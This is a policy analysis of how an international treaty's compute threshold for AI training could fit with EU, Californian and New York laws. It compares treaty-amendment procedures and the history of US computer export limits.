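A treaty can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a uniform threshold that every state must use. Under a minimum standard, a state may choose a lower threshold and so regulate more models than the treaty requires. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also sets a minimum and expressly allows stricter national measures. A treaty that does not address whether states may set stricter rules will usually allow them to, since a state can regulate additional models and still keep its promise to regulate the ones the treaty covers.

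The draft Article IV appears to set a minimum standard. It obliges states to prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP but does not stop them from prohibiting smaller runs. Aguirre also sets a minimum for national rules for chip manufacturers, which would have to be "at least as strong as those imposed in the US".

The choice between a minimum standard and a uniform threshold matters most when the threshold is high. If the treaty set 10^27 as a minimum standard, the EU, California and New York could keep their current thresholds. If it set 10^27 as a uniform threshold, the EU would have to raise its threshold a hundredfold and the two states would have to raise theirs tenfold, and none of the three laws would then cover a publicly known model. With a uniform threshold of 10^26, only the EU would have to change its threshold, which would exempt most of the models that Epoch lists. The EU might also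 have to give up its power to designate models below the threshold.

A uniform number would let developers plan for one threshold worldwide and make it easier for regulators to accept each other's decisions. Some governments might also insist on one to limit regulation elsewhere. Puzder's statement suggests that the current American administration would be more interested in an agreement if it limited European regulation.

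However, a safety treaty mainly has to stop states from attracting developers with weaker rules, and a minimum is enough for that. A minimum also lets a state act quickly when it discovers a danger below the threshold. Common forms and a common counting method would give developers much of the benefit of uniformity without taking away this freedom.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes another way to enforce a minimum. National laws would remain separate, but an international agency would monitor whether they met common standards. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced AI chips. Under this plan, the EU could keep its own threshold if its law met the common standards. The United States would need a national system to certify, which two state laws would not provide.

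### Would 10^26 fit every law unchanged?

The case for 10^26 is that California, New York and reportedly South Korea already use it, and the EU's lower presumption also covers models above 10^26. If the treaty set 10^26 as a minimum, all of these governments could join without changing their thresholds, and negotiators would have one less issue to settle. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 as an emerging standard for additional scrutiny.

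Two laws with the same compute threshold cover the same models only if they count compute in the same way. If California leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, a model could exceed 10^26 FLOP under the European count but not under California's. A treaty could count compute in a third way. Aguirre would count the compute used to train a larger model towards the total for a smaller model distilled from it. If the larger model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the smaller one 5 × 10^24, the smaller one would count as 3.05 × 10^26 FLOP under his definition. It would be above the treaty threshold but below the EU's, because the European count leaves out the larger model's training.

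A definition can also count too little compute. The draft text of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so on a literal reading most of that work would not count. A treaty therefore needs its own counting rule, which each government would have to adopt, at least for treaty purposes.

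A separate treaty limit on post-training would also require a new EU rule for companies that modify existing models, even if the treaty's main threshold were 10^26 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies Llama 3.1 405B normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would set their ban on post-training at less than a hundredth of that amount.

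Models that a developer never places on the market are a larger problem for the EU. The proposed treaties regulate training because a model could be dangerous before anyone sells it. Suppose a company trained a model in France with 3 × 10^26 operations and used it only for internal research. A treaty worded like Article IV would clearly require France to regulate the model, but it is uncertain whether the AI Act would apply. To close this gap, EU legislators would have to regulate training above the treaty threshold even if the model is never placed on the market. California's law fits such a treaty better because it already applies when training begins.

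None of the three laws is suited to controlling what governments do themselves. Miotti's draft covers military as well as civilian development, and Article IV bars each country from training above the limit. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under American constitutional law, a US state cannot regulate federal government operations. If the US Department of Energy trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at one of its California laboratories, SB 53 would not bring the United States into compliance with the treaty.

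The EU's rebuttable presumption could also conflict with a treaty. If the treaty required a licence for every run above 10^26, the EU would breach it by exempting such a model from regulation because the provider had shown that it was weak. The Commission should rarely accept that argument for a model at least ten times over the European threshold.

Negotiators could remove the conflict by allowing states to exempt models that an independent evaluation finds harmless. MIRI's draft leaves room for exceptions based on use, such as for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These would not match the EU's exceptions. A powerful medical model might be exempt under the treaty but not in the EU, while a weak chatbot could leave the EU's category and still be covered by the treaty.

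Finally, the American laws fit the treaty only if it lets states impose fewer requirements on developers with low revenue. California's law sets no civil penalty for developers in the lower tier, but treaties often require states to punish violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each state to criminalize the activities it prohibits. If an AI treaty contained a similar clause, California's rules for the lower tier would not satisfy it.

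The laws also impose different duties. CSIS compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A treaty limited to these measures would require few changes for large developers of released models. Requiring notice before training would mean more changes, since neither California nor New York has that rule. A treaty that required licences would need new legislation in both the United States and Europe.

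The argument for 10^26 therefore gets the numbers right but misdescribes the laws as a whole. It is also based on convenience. MIRI's researchers would consider 10^26 a hundred times too high as the threshold for a ban, and American legislators' choice of that number for transparency reports does not address the researchers' concern.

### Should a treaty have a revenue qualifier?

The thresholds Koopmanschap and Barten collected are all amounts of compute, numbers of chips or processing speeds, and none depends on a developer's revenue. But negotiators would have to consider adding a revenue condition if the United States wanted to build on California's approach.

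The main reason to include one is to protect new companies, which have less staff and money to spare for compliance. Treaty duties that discouraged start-ups would strengthen the companies that already lead the field. Countries whose AI companies are still small might also be more willing to join if those companies could face lighter rules. The loss of safety would be small at present, because no developer is publicly known to be in the American laws' lower tier.

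Belfield replies that a company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford to comply. He expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs, and only a few very large companies to conduct such runs. If he is right, a compute threshold already spares small companies, and a revenue qualifier would mainly help developers with wealthy backers and little revenue.

That weakness is more serious in a treaty than in a state law. If the treaty exempted developers below $500 million in revenue, a country could place its largest project in a government laboratory with no revenue and still comply. Rival governments would be reluctant to accept a limit with such an obvious loophole.

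Revenue is also hard to measure consistently across borders. If a European developer earns €450 million, its revenue is about $518 million at an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, above a $500 million threshold. At $1.05, its revenue is about $473 million, so it would fall below the threshold without any change in its business. Countries also account for grants, affiliates and state contracts differently. To verify revenue, inspectors would need access to company accounts as well as the ability to check how many chips a data centre holds.

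For any ban, licence or duty to declare a training run, the case against a revenue qualifier is stronger than the case for one. Having few customers does not make a developer's model safer, and other states need to know about large runs whoever conducts them. A qualifier is easier to justify for duties such as publishing detailed reports. A treaty could impose the core duties on every developer above the threshold and let each state simplify the rest for smaller companies. The United States could then keep two tiers, but it would have to add the core duties to the lower one.

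Negotiators could also use the compute threshold to help small developers. Aguirre proposes strict liability for harm from highly capable AI, so developers would have to pay even if they were not at fault. He would exempt models whose compute is at most a tenth of his compute caps. Such an exemption doesn't require company accounts or favor state laboratories over private ones.

### Who would act in the EU

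The EU could join a treaty in its own name. The Council would authorise the negotiations, the Commission would normally conduct them, and the Council would conclude the agreement after Parliament consented. In 2024 the EU signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that contains no compute threshold.

Under Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, international agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. They also take precedence over ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act, so officials and courts would have to interpret the Act in line with the treaty as far as the Act's wording allowed. If the treaty required regulation of all models above 10^26, for example, the Commission would have a strong reason to reject almost any rebuttal for a model above that number.

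Imposing a licence or a ban would require new legislation, not just a new interpretation of existing law, because a promise by states to prohibit certain training runs does not by itself establish where a company must apply or what fine it faces. The EU would have to amend the AI Act or pass a separate regulation, with the agreement of Parliament and the Council. The Commission could adjust its counting guidelines on its own, as long as they remained consistent with the Act.

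Covering military AI training would complicate ratification in the EU. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so a treaty covering it would probably need the member states as parties alongside the EU. All 27 would have to ratify it under their own constitutions, which can take a long time. The member states signed the EU's trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and some had still not ratified it in 2025. A treaty limited to civilian development could come into force sooner, but it would leave out some of the projects that rival governments would worry about most.

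### Who would act in the United States

A treaty would bind the United States, and the federal government would have to carry it out. California and New York cannot join one, because the Constitution forbids states to make treaties. They could change their thresholds to match the treaty's, but Congress could not order them to. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court confirmed that the federal government may not command state legislatures to pass or keep particular laws.

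Relying on the states would leave large gaps even if the treaty used the same threshold as their laws. Only California, New York and probably Illinois have laws of this kind. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only there, New York's law would not apply, and it is doubtful that California's would. The treaty would still require the United States to prevent or license that training run.

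Congress would have to pass a federal law. The president could first seek approval of the treaty from two-thirds of the Senate or from ordinary majorities in both houses, but approval alone might not change domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties take effect in American courts only once Congress has passed legislation, and that the president cannot fill the gap by ordering a state to comply. A clause in which each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" training would probably count as a promise to legislate later, so the president could not use it to lower California's threshold by decree.

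If Congress set a federal threshold of 10^25, California would not have to amend SB 53. A developer whose largest model was between 10^25 and 10^26 would have only federal duties, and a developer with a model above 10^26 could comply with both laws. If the two laws conflicted, the federal law would prevail, because the Constitution ranks federal statutes and treaties above state law. Congress could also preempt, or displace, state AI laws that did not conflict with the federal law.

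Federal preemption of state AI laws has been in dispute throughout Trump's second term. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 then created a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace them with a light national framework. A bill to carry out a treaty would give both sides another occasion to argue about preemption.

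The wording of that bill could matter more than the treaty threshold. Suppose the treaty set a minimum of 10^27 and Congress adopted that number while preempting all state laws on frontier models. Developers of models between 10^26 and 10^27, such as Grok 4 by Epoch's estimate, would lose their state duties without gaining federal ones. The outside evaluations that Illinois requires, according to CSIS, would also no longer be mandatory. If Congress instead let states keep stricter rules, the same treaty would leave all of these duties in place.

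The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzed one frontier developer's blueprint for regulation and found that the blueprint specified preemption in far more detail than it defined its thresholds. If Congress started from such a text, it could displace the state laws before deciding which models the federal law would cover.

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 makes a federal AI law more plausible, but it helps the EU less than von der Leyen's remarks might suggest. Congress can set a national compute threshold without a treaty if the president signs the bill or two-thirds of each house vote to override his veto, but it cannot negotiate or ratify a treaty in his place.

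## Keeping a treaty threshold and national thresholds in step

If every national law matches the treaty when it takes effect, and the treaty sets a minimum standard, states won't have to act if the treaty later raises its threshold, but they will have to lower their own thresholds by the treaty's deadline if it lowers its threshold. As training becomes more efficient, a treaty meant to track a fixed level of danger would need to lower its threshold. Some treaties can change a number within eight months, but an ordinary California statute can take longer than that to come into force.

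### Ways to change a treaty number

The slowest method is a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted one in Kigali on 15 October 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, to the chemicals the treaty controls. The United Nations' *Adoption of Amendment* set it to take effect on 1 January 2019 if at least twenty parties had ratified it by then. It took effect on that date (United Nations, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2016), but the United States ratified it only in October 2022. If training became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 700-fold in the six years between the amendment's adoption and US ratification.

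The protocol has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for changing the limits on chemicals it already controls. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat must send proposals to the parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on them. If the parties can't reach consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it. According to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties.

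In November 2018 the parties adjusted the limits on a group of refrigerant gases. The UN sent its notice on 21 December (*Adoption of Adjustments*, United Nations, 2018), so the new limits applied from 21 June 2019, about seven months after the decision. An adjustment of 7 December 1995 applied after eight months (*Adoption of Adjustments*, United Nations, 1996).

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls in schedules, and parties can make technical changes to the schedules without ratification. The director-general of the organisation that runs the treaty evaluates a proposal within 60 days, and its Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If the Council supports the change, parties have another 90 days to object. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. Approved changes normally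 bind all parties 180 days after the director-general announces them.

The parties first changed the schedules after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks that October. The conference adopted the change on 27 November 2019, and it took effect on 7 June 2020, almost twenty months after the proposal.

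Maritime treaties use tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every state that doesn't object in time. Governments turned to this method in the 1970s because amendments to the 1960 ship safety convention needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and never came into force. Under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, an amendment to a technical annex normally counts as accepted after a period of at least ten months, and takes effect six months later. Only objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, can block it. In October 2018, the parties banned ships from carrying fuel with more than 0.50% sulphur unless they clean their exhaust. The ban counted as accepted on 1 September 2019 and applied from 1 March 2020.

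| Method | Example | Time from adoption to effect | Can a state stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | Montreal Protocol, Kigali 2016 | 26 months | Yes, by not ratifying |
| Adjustment by vote | Montreal Protocol, November 2018 | 7 months | No |
| Change to a technical annex | Chemical weapons schedules, November 2019 | 6 months | No |
| Tacit acceptance | MARPOL, October 2018 | 16 months | Yes, by objecting in time |

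An adjustment procedure like Montreal's would suit an AI treaty best, since it is designed to change the numbers for things a treaty already covers. However, it binds even states that vote against a change, so the countries with the most AI chips might refuse to join. Tacit acceptance would worry them less, because they could opt out of a change by objecting. But only a few countries can train the largest models, so a single objection could leave much of the world's frontier training outside the new limit. Negotiators could copy the tonnage rule and let countries with half of the world's AI computing power block a change, though that would probably give the United States a veto by itself.

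### Computing limits in export controls

The closest precedent for a moving compute threshold is the American limit on computer exports. For decades the United States has required licences to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. These limits are based on a machine's speed rather than the compute used in a training run, but both kinds of threshold become outdated as hardware improves.

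Until 2006, officials measured speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the limits repeatedly. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO pointed out that MTOPS indicate a computer's raw performance, not how well it runs a particular program.

In January 1996 the limit for China, Russia, India and about 47 other countries was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). By early 2000 the civilian limit was 20,000, and that August a single limit of 28,000 replaced the separate ones. President Clinton raised it to 85,000 in January 2001. A year later President Bush raised it to 190,000, about 27 times the civilian limit of six years earlier.

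The government based each limit on the computers that manufacturers were about to sell. It chose 28,000 MTOPS because it expected eight-processor machines running at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. It raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in anticipation of computers with up to 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, according to IT World Canada. Officials argued that once such machines were common, nobody could control their export.

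GAO, however, concluded in 1998 testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, that the countries concerned could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. A 1998 law began requiring a report to Congress before each increase. The report had to cover foreign availability, all military uses of the newly freed computers, and the effect on national security. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses that ran on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. In *Export Controls* (2001) and *Export Controls* (2002), GAO also found the reasons for the next two increases inadequate.

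A more basic weakness was that the limits applied to single machines. By 1999 engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters with a combined speed of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit set in August 2000. GAO therefore called the system ineffective. But its 2002 review found that the higher limit would let countries of concern buy computers they had had difficulty building themselves. Clusters were also harder to operate than to assemble, so the limits probably still slowed some buyers. A threshold on total training compute avoids part of this problem because it counts all the operations in a training run, however many machines share the work.

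### From MTOPS to Adjusted Peak Performance

Changing the unit took much longer than raising the number. Experts had proposed alternatives to MTOPS since 1999, and GAO reported in 2000 that both government officials and industry considered the measure outdated. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export rules, did not replace it with Adjusted Peak Performance until April 2006, in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

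Adjusted Peak Performance counts only double-precision operations, which use 64-bit numbers. It multiplies a computer's speed by 0.9 if the machine has vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). A computer that performs 10 trillion of these operations per second scores 9 WT if it has vector processors and 3 WT if it doesn't. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to treat vector supercomputers more strictly because they mattered more for weapons research and were harder to obtain.

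The new formula left out operations on shorter numbers because counting them had exaggerated the scientific value of cheap processors. Most AI training now relies on those operations. Nvidia's A100 chip is 16 times as fast at 16-bit operations as at double-precision ones, so the formula ignores most of what makes the chip useful for AI. A treaty body that could change the threshold's value but not its formula would be unable to correct a mistake like this one.

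The United States now sets these limits with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls. The members agree on each limit by consensus, and each then changes its own rules. The table shows when the group agreed on each limit and when the United States changed its rule to match.

| Agreed | Limit | American rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | April 2006 | 4 months |
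| December 2009 | 1.5 WT | June 2011 | 18 months |
| December 2011 | 3 WT | July 2012 | 7 months |
| December 2013 | 8 WT | August 2014 | 8 months |
| December 2015 | 12.5 WT | September 2016 | 9 months |
| December 2016 | 16 WT | September 2017 | 9 months |
| December 2017 | 29 WT | Late 2018 | 10 months |
| December 2021 | 70 WT | March 2023 | 15 months |

The limit rose 93-fold in 17 years, or about 31% a year, while the reasons for raising it hardly changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) attributes the rise to 70 WT to servers with 32 processor sockets that were approaching 29 WT, and to growing demand in fields such as banking and health care. The members wanted enough margin for a few years of growth. GAO repeated its earlier objection in its 2006 review, *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer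 Control Threshold*, which found that the report on the new formula still did not fully meet the three requirements of the 1998 law.

The delays are more worrying for an AI treaty. The law requires the report to reach Congress 60 days before a new limit applies, but most of the delay came before the report was sent. Congress received the report on the limit agreed in December 2009 only in February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The report on the limit agreed in December 2021 arrived in January 2023. The government spent most of that time preparing the change internally, even though no legislature had to vote on it.

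These delays did little harm to security because the limits only went up. A country that raised its limit late kept stricter controls than the others, which annoyed its exporters. If an AI treaty lowered its threshold, a country that was late to lower its own would break the agreement, and its developers could keep training models that their competitors elsewhere could not.

### A cut with six months' notice

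Suppose the treaty body lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and gives states six months to comply. The table covers a decision in February, early in the legislative year, and one in October, after California's legislature has adjourned. The dates assume that officials start work on the day of the decision and that only the threshold has to change.

| Law | Decision on 1 February 2029, deadline 1 August 2029 | Decision on 1 October 2029, deadline 1 April 2030 |
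|---|---|---|
| EU, if its threshold is still 10^25 | Already complies | Already complies |
| EU, if it has raised its threshold to 10^26 | July 2029, or October if Parliament or the Council extends its review | March 2030, or June after an extension |
| California, ordinary statute | January 2030 | January 2031 |
| California, statute passed by two-thirds of each house | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 |
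| New York, if the governor and legislative leaders agree | May 2029 | April 2030 |

With an ordinary statute, California would miss the deadline by five months in one case and nine in the other. New York could comply, though after the October decision it would have almost no time to spare, and a political dispute could delay its law by a year. The EU is safest if it has not changed its threshold. If it has moved to 10^26, as advised, it can comply only if neither Parliament nor the Council asks for more time.

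Since state laws alone would leave gaps, Congress could set a national threshold and tell an agency to keep it in line with the treaty. But if the agency worked as fast as the Bureau of Industry and Security has since 2005, it would typically need about nine months for each update. Only one of the bureau's eight changes to the computer limit would have met a six-month deadline.

Lowering the threshold also affects models already in training. A developer that begins a run of 4 × 10^25 operations in May 2029, when the threshold is still 10^26, would be above the new threshold by August. If the treaty requires only a declaration, the developer can file one during the run. If it requires a licence, the treaty must specify whether the run may continue while the developer waits for one. Otherwise, companies will rush to start large runs before the threshold drops.

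### Referring to the annex "as amended"

A national law can set its threshold at the number in the treaty's annex "as amended". Every change to the annex then changes the national threshold on the same day, without a separate update to the law.

EU law already comes close to this. The EU's regulation on exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, lets the Commission update its control list by delegated act when the Wassenaar states change theirs. EU shipping rules refer to the up-to-date versions of several maritime conventions, though the EU can exclude a change that would lower safety standards. An automatic reference in the AI Act would take away Parliament's chance to object. The Council would keep some control, because it adopts the EU's position before a treaty body makes a binding decision.

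In the United States, constitutional limits on delegating legislative power are an obstacle to letting a treaty body change national thresholds. Federal courts usually allow Congress to delegate decisions to a federal agency, but they have not settled how far it can let an international body change domestic law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties limited how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, the Environmental Protection Agency could allow. The federal appeals court in Washington treated the decision as a political commitment that American courts could not enforce. The court reasoned that reading it as law would raise serious doubts about giving legislative power to an international body. The case concerned exemptions rather than an adjustment under Article 2(9) of the protocol, so courts might be more willing to enforce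 changes under a treaty that expressly made them binding.

The Clean Air Act uses a safer method. If the parties to the Montreal Protocol speed up the phase-out of a chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency must issue a regulation with a faster schedule. The agency acts on an instruction from Congress, and the public can comment on the draft regulation. An AI law could use the same method and set a deadline for the agency, so that the regulation does not take 15 or 18 months.

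State law can also make it hard to tie a threshold to a treaty. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), California's Supreme Court held that a state law giving foreigners property rights according to existing treaties had adopted the treaty with Japan as it stood when the law was passed, so the rights continued after the treaty ended. The court noted that adopting another government's future rules is generally an unconstitutional delegation. It has since become more flexible. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), it allowed a city to tie its firefighters' pay to what Los Angeles paid, because the city's voters would have made the basic policy choice. California could defend a reference to a treaty annex on that ground, but a developer that suddenly fell under the law would have a good reason to sue.

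New York's constitution forbids the legislature from making existing law part of an act merely by referring to it. Courts have read this ban narrowly, but the state still thought it needed a constitutional amendment in 1959 to let its income tax follow future changes in federal tax law.

Both states could reduce the risk by voting on the lower number in advance. A statute might set the threshold at 10^26 and provide that it falls to 10^25 if the treaty body adopts that figure. The legislature would then have chosen both numbers itself. Since *The Brig Aurora* in 1813, the US Supreme Court has accepted federal laws that depend on a future event. Voting in advance works only for numbers that legislators foresee, but this is easy if the treaty threshold changes by a factor of ten each time.

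A reference also avoids the errors of copying a number into several places. One American rule on computer exports to countries that support terrorism had its own figure of 500 MTOPS. The main limit passed that level in 1998 and kept rising, but officials repeatedly overlooked the figure in the terrorism rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006.

### Longer notice

The treaty could give countries 18 months to comply instead of six. California could then comply by passing an ordinary statute after either decision, and an American agency would probably have enough time too.

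A long notice period means that a new threshold is already outdated when it takes effect. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations on the day of the decision takes about 5.8 × 10^24 after six months and 1.9 × 10^24 after 18. A treaty body that gives long notice should therefore choose the threshold it will need when the change takes effect. It could also circulate proposals well before the vote, as the Montreal Protocol's secretariat does, so that legislatures can prepare bills while the negotiations continue. Newly discovered dangers would still require an emergency procedure with a shorter notice period.

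### A shared technical body

A shared body of experts could recommend changes to the thresholds and maintain one method of counting compute. Under the Montreal Protocol, adjustments must be based on regular scientific assessments. The American export limits had no equivalent requirement. The executive branch, which wanted to raise the limits, wrote the justification itself and relied on information from industry, and GAO could only criticise the result. According to GAO, Congress never acted on GAO's 2002 suggestion to require a full assessment before any change.

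Belfield suggests that his proposed international agency could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. He expects the compute threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A treaty designed to track a fixed level of danger would instead lower the threshold, so governments would first have to tell the agency which aim to pursue. A published recommendation from the agency would give legislators early warning and a reason to act, but the agency would not shorten any national procedure.

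The agency would also have to know where the chips are before it lowered the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that once every AI chip is in a monitored facility, a lower threshold makes enforcement more expensive but does not by itself make it fail. However, finding chips that never entered the system becomes much harder. They cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. States should therefore declare their chips when the treaty begins, down to the smallest clusters that a later threshold might cover. If they declare only clusters large enough for 10^26 operations, inspectors would have to search for the smaller ones after the threshold is lowered, when their owners have a reason to hide them.

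### Several numbers in place of one

A treaty could attach light duties to a low threshold and strict duties to a higher one, as most of the published proposals do. Suppose developers must declare training runs above 10^25 operations and need a licence for those above 10^26. If the treaty body later lowers the licensing threshold to 10^25, states will still have to extend the licensing duty, but national authorities will already have a list of the developers it covers, and those developers will already count their compute in the required way.

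Each additional threshold is another number to keep up to date. Besides the main limit, the American export rules have separate limits for software and technology that vary by destination country. Officials can easily forget to update one, as the 500 MTOPS figure shows. Two thresholds are probably manageable if both are in the same annex.

National laws can provide a similar cushion without any change to the treaty. In the timeline, the EU complied on the day of the decision only because its own threshold was already a tenth of the treaty's. If California and New York lowered the threshold for their basic duties to 10^25 and kept the heavier ones at 10^26, their lists of developers would also be ready before a cut in the treaty threshold. The drawback is that companies between the two thresholds would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents years before the treaty required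 anything of them.
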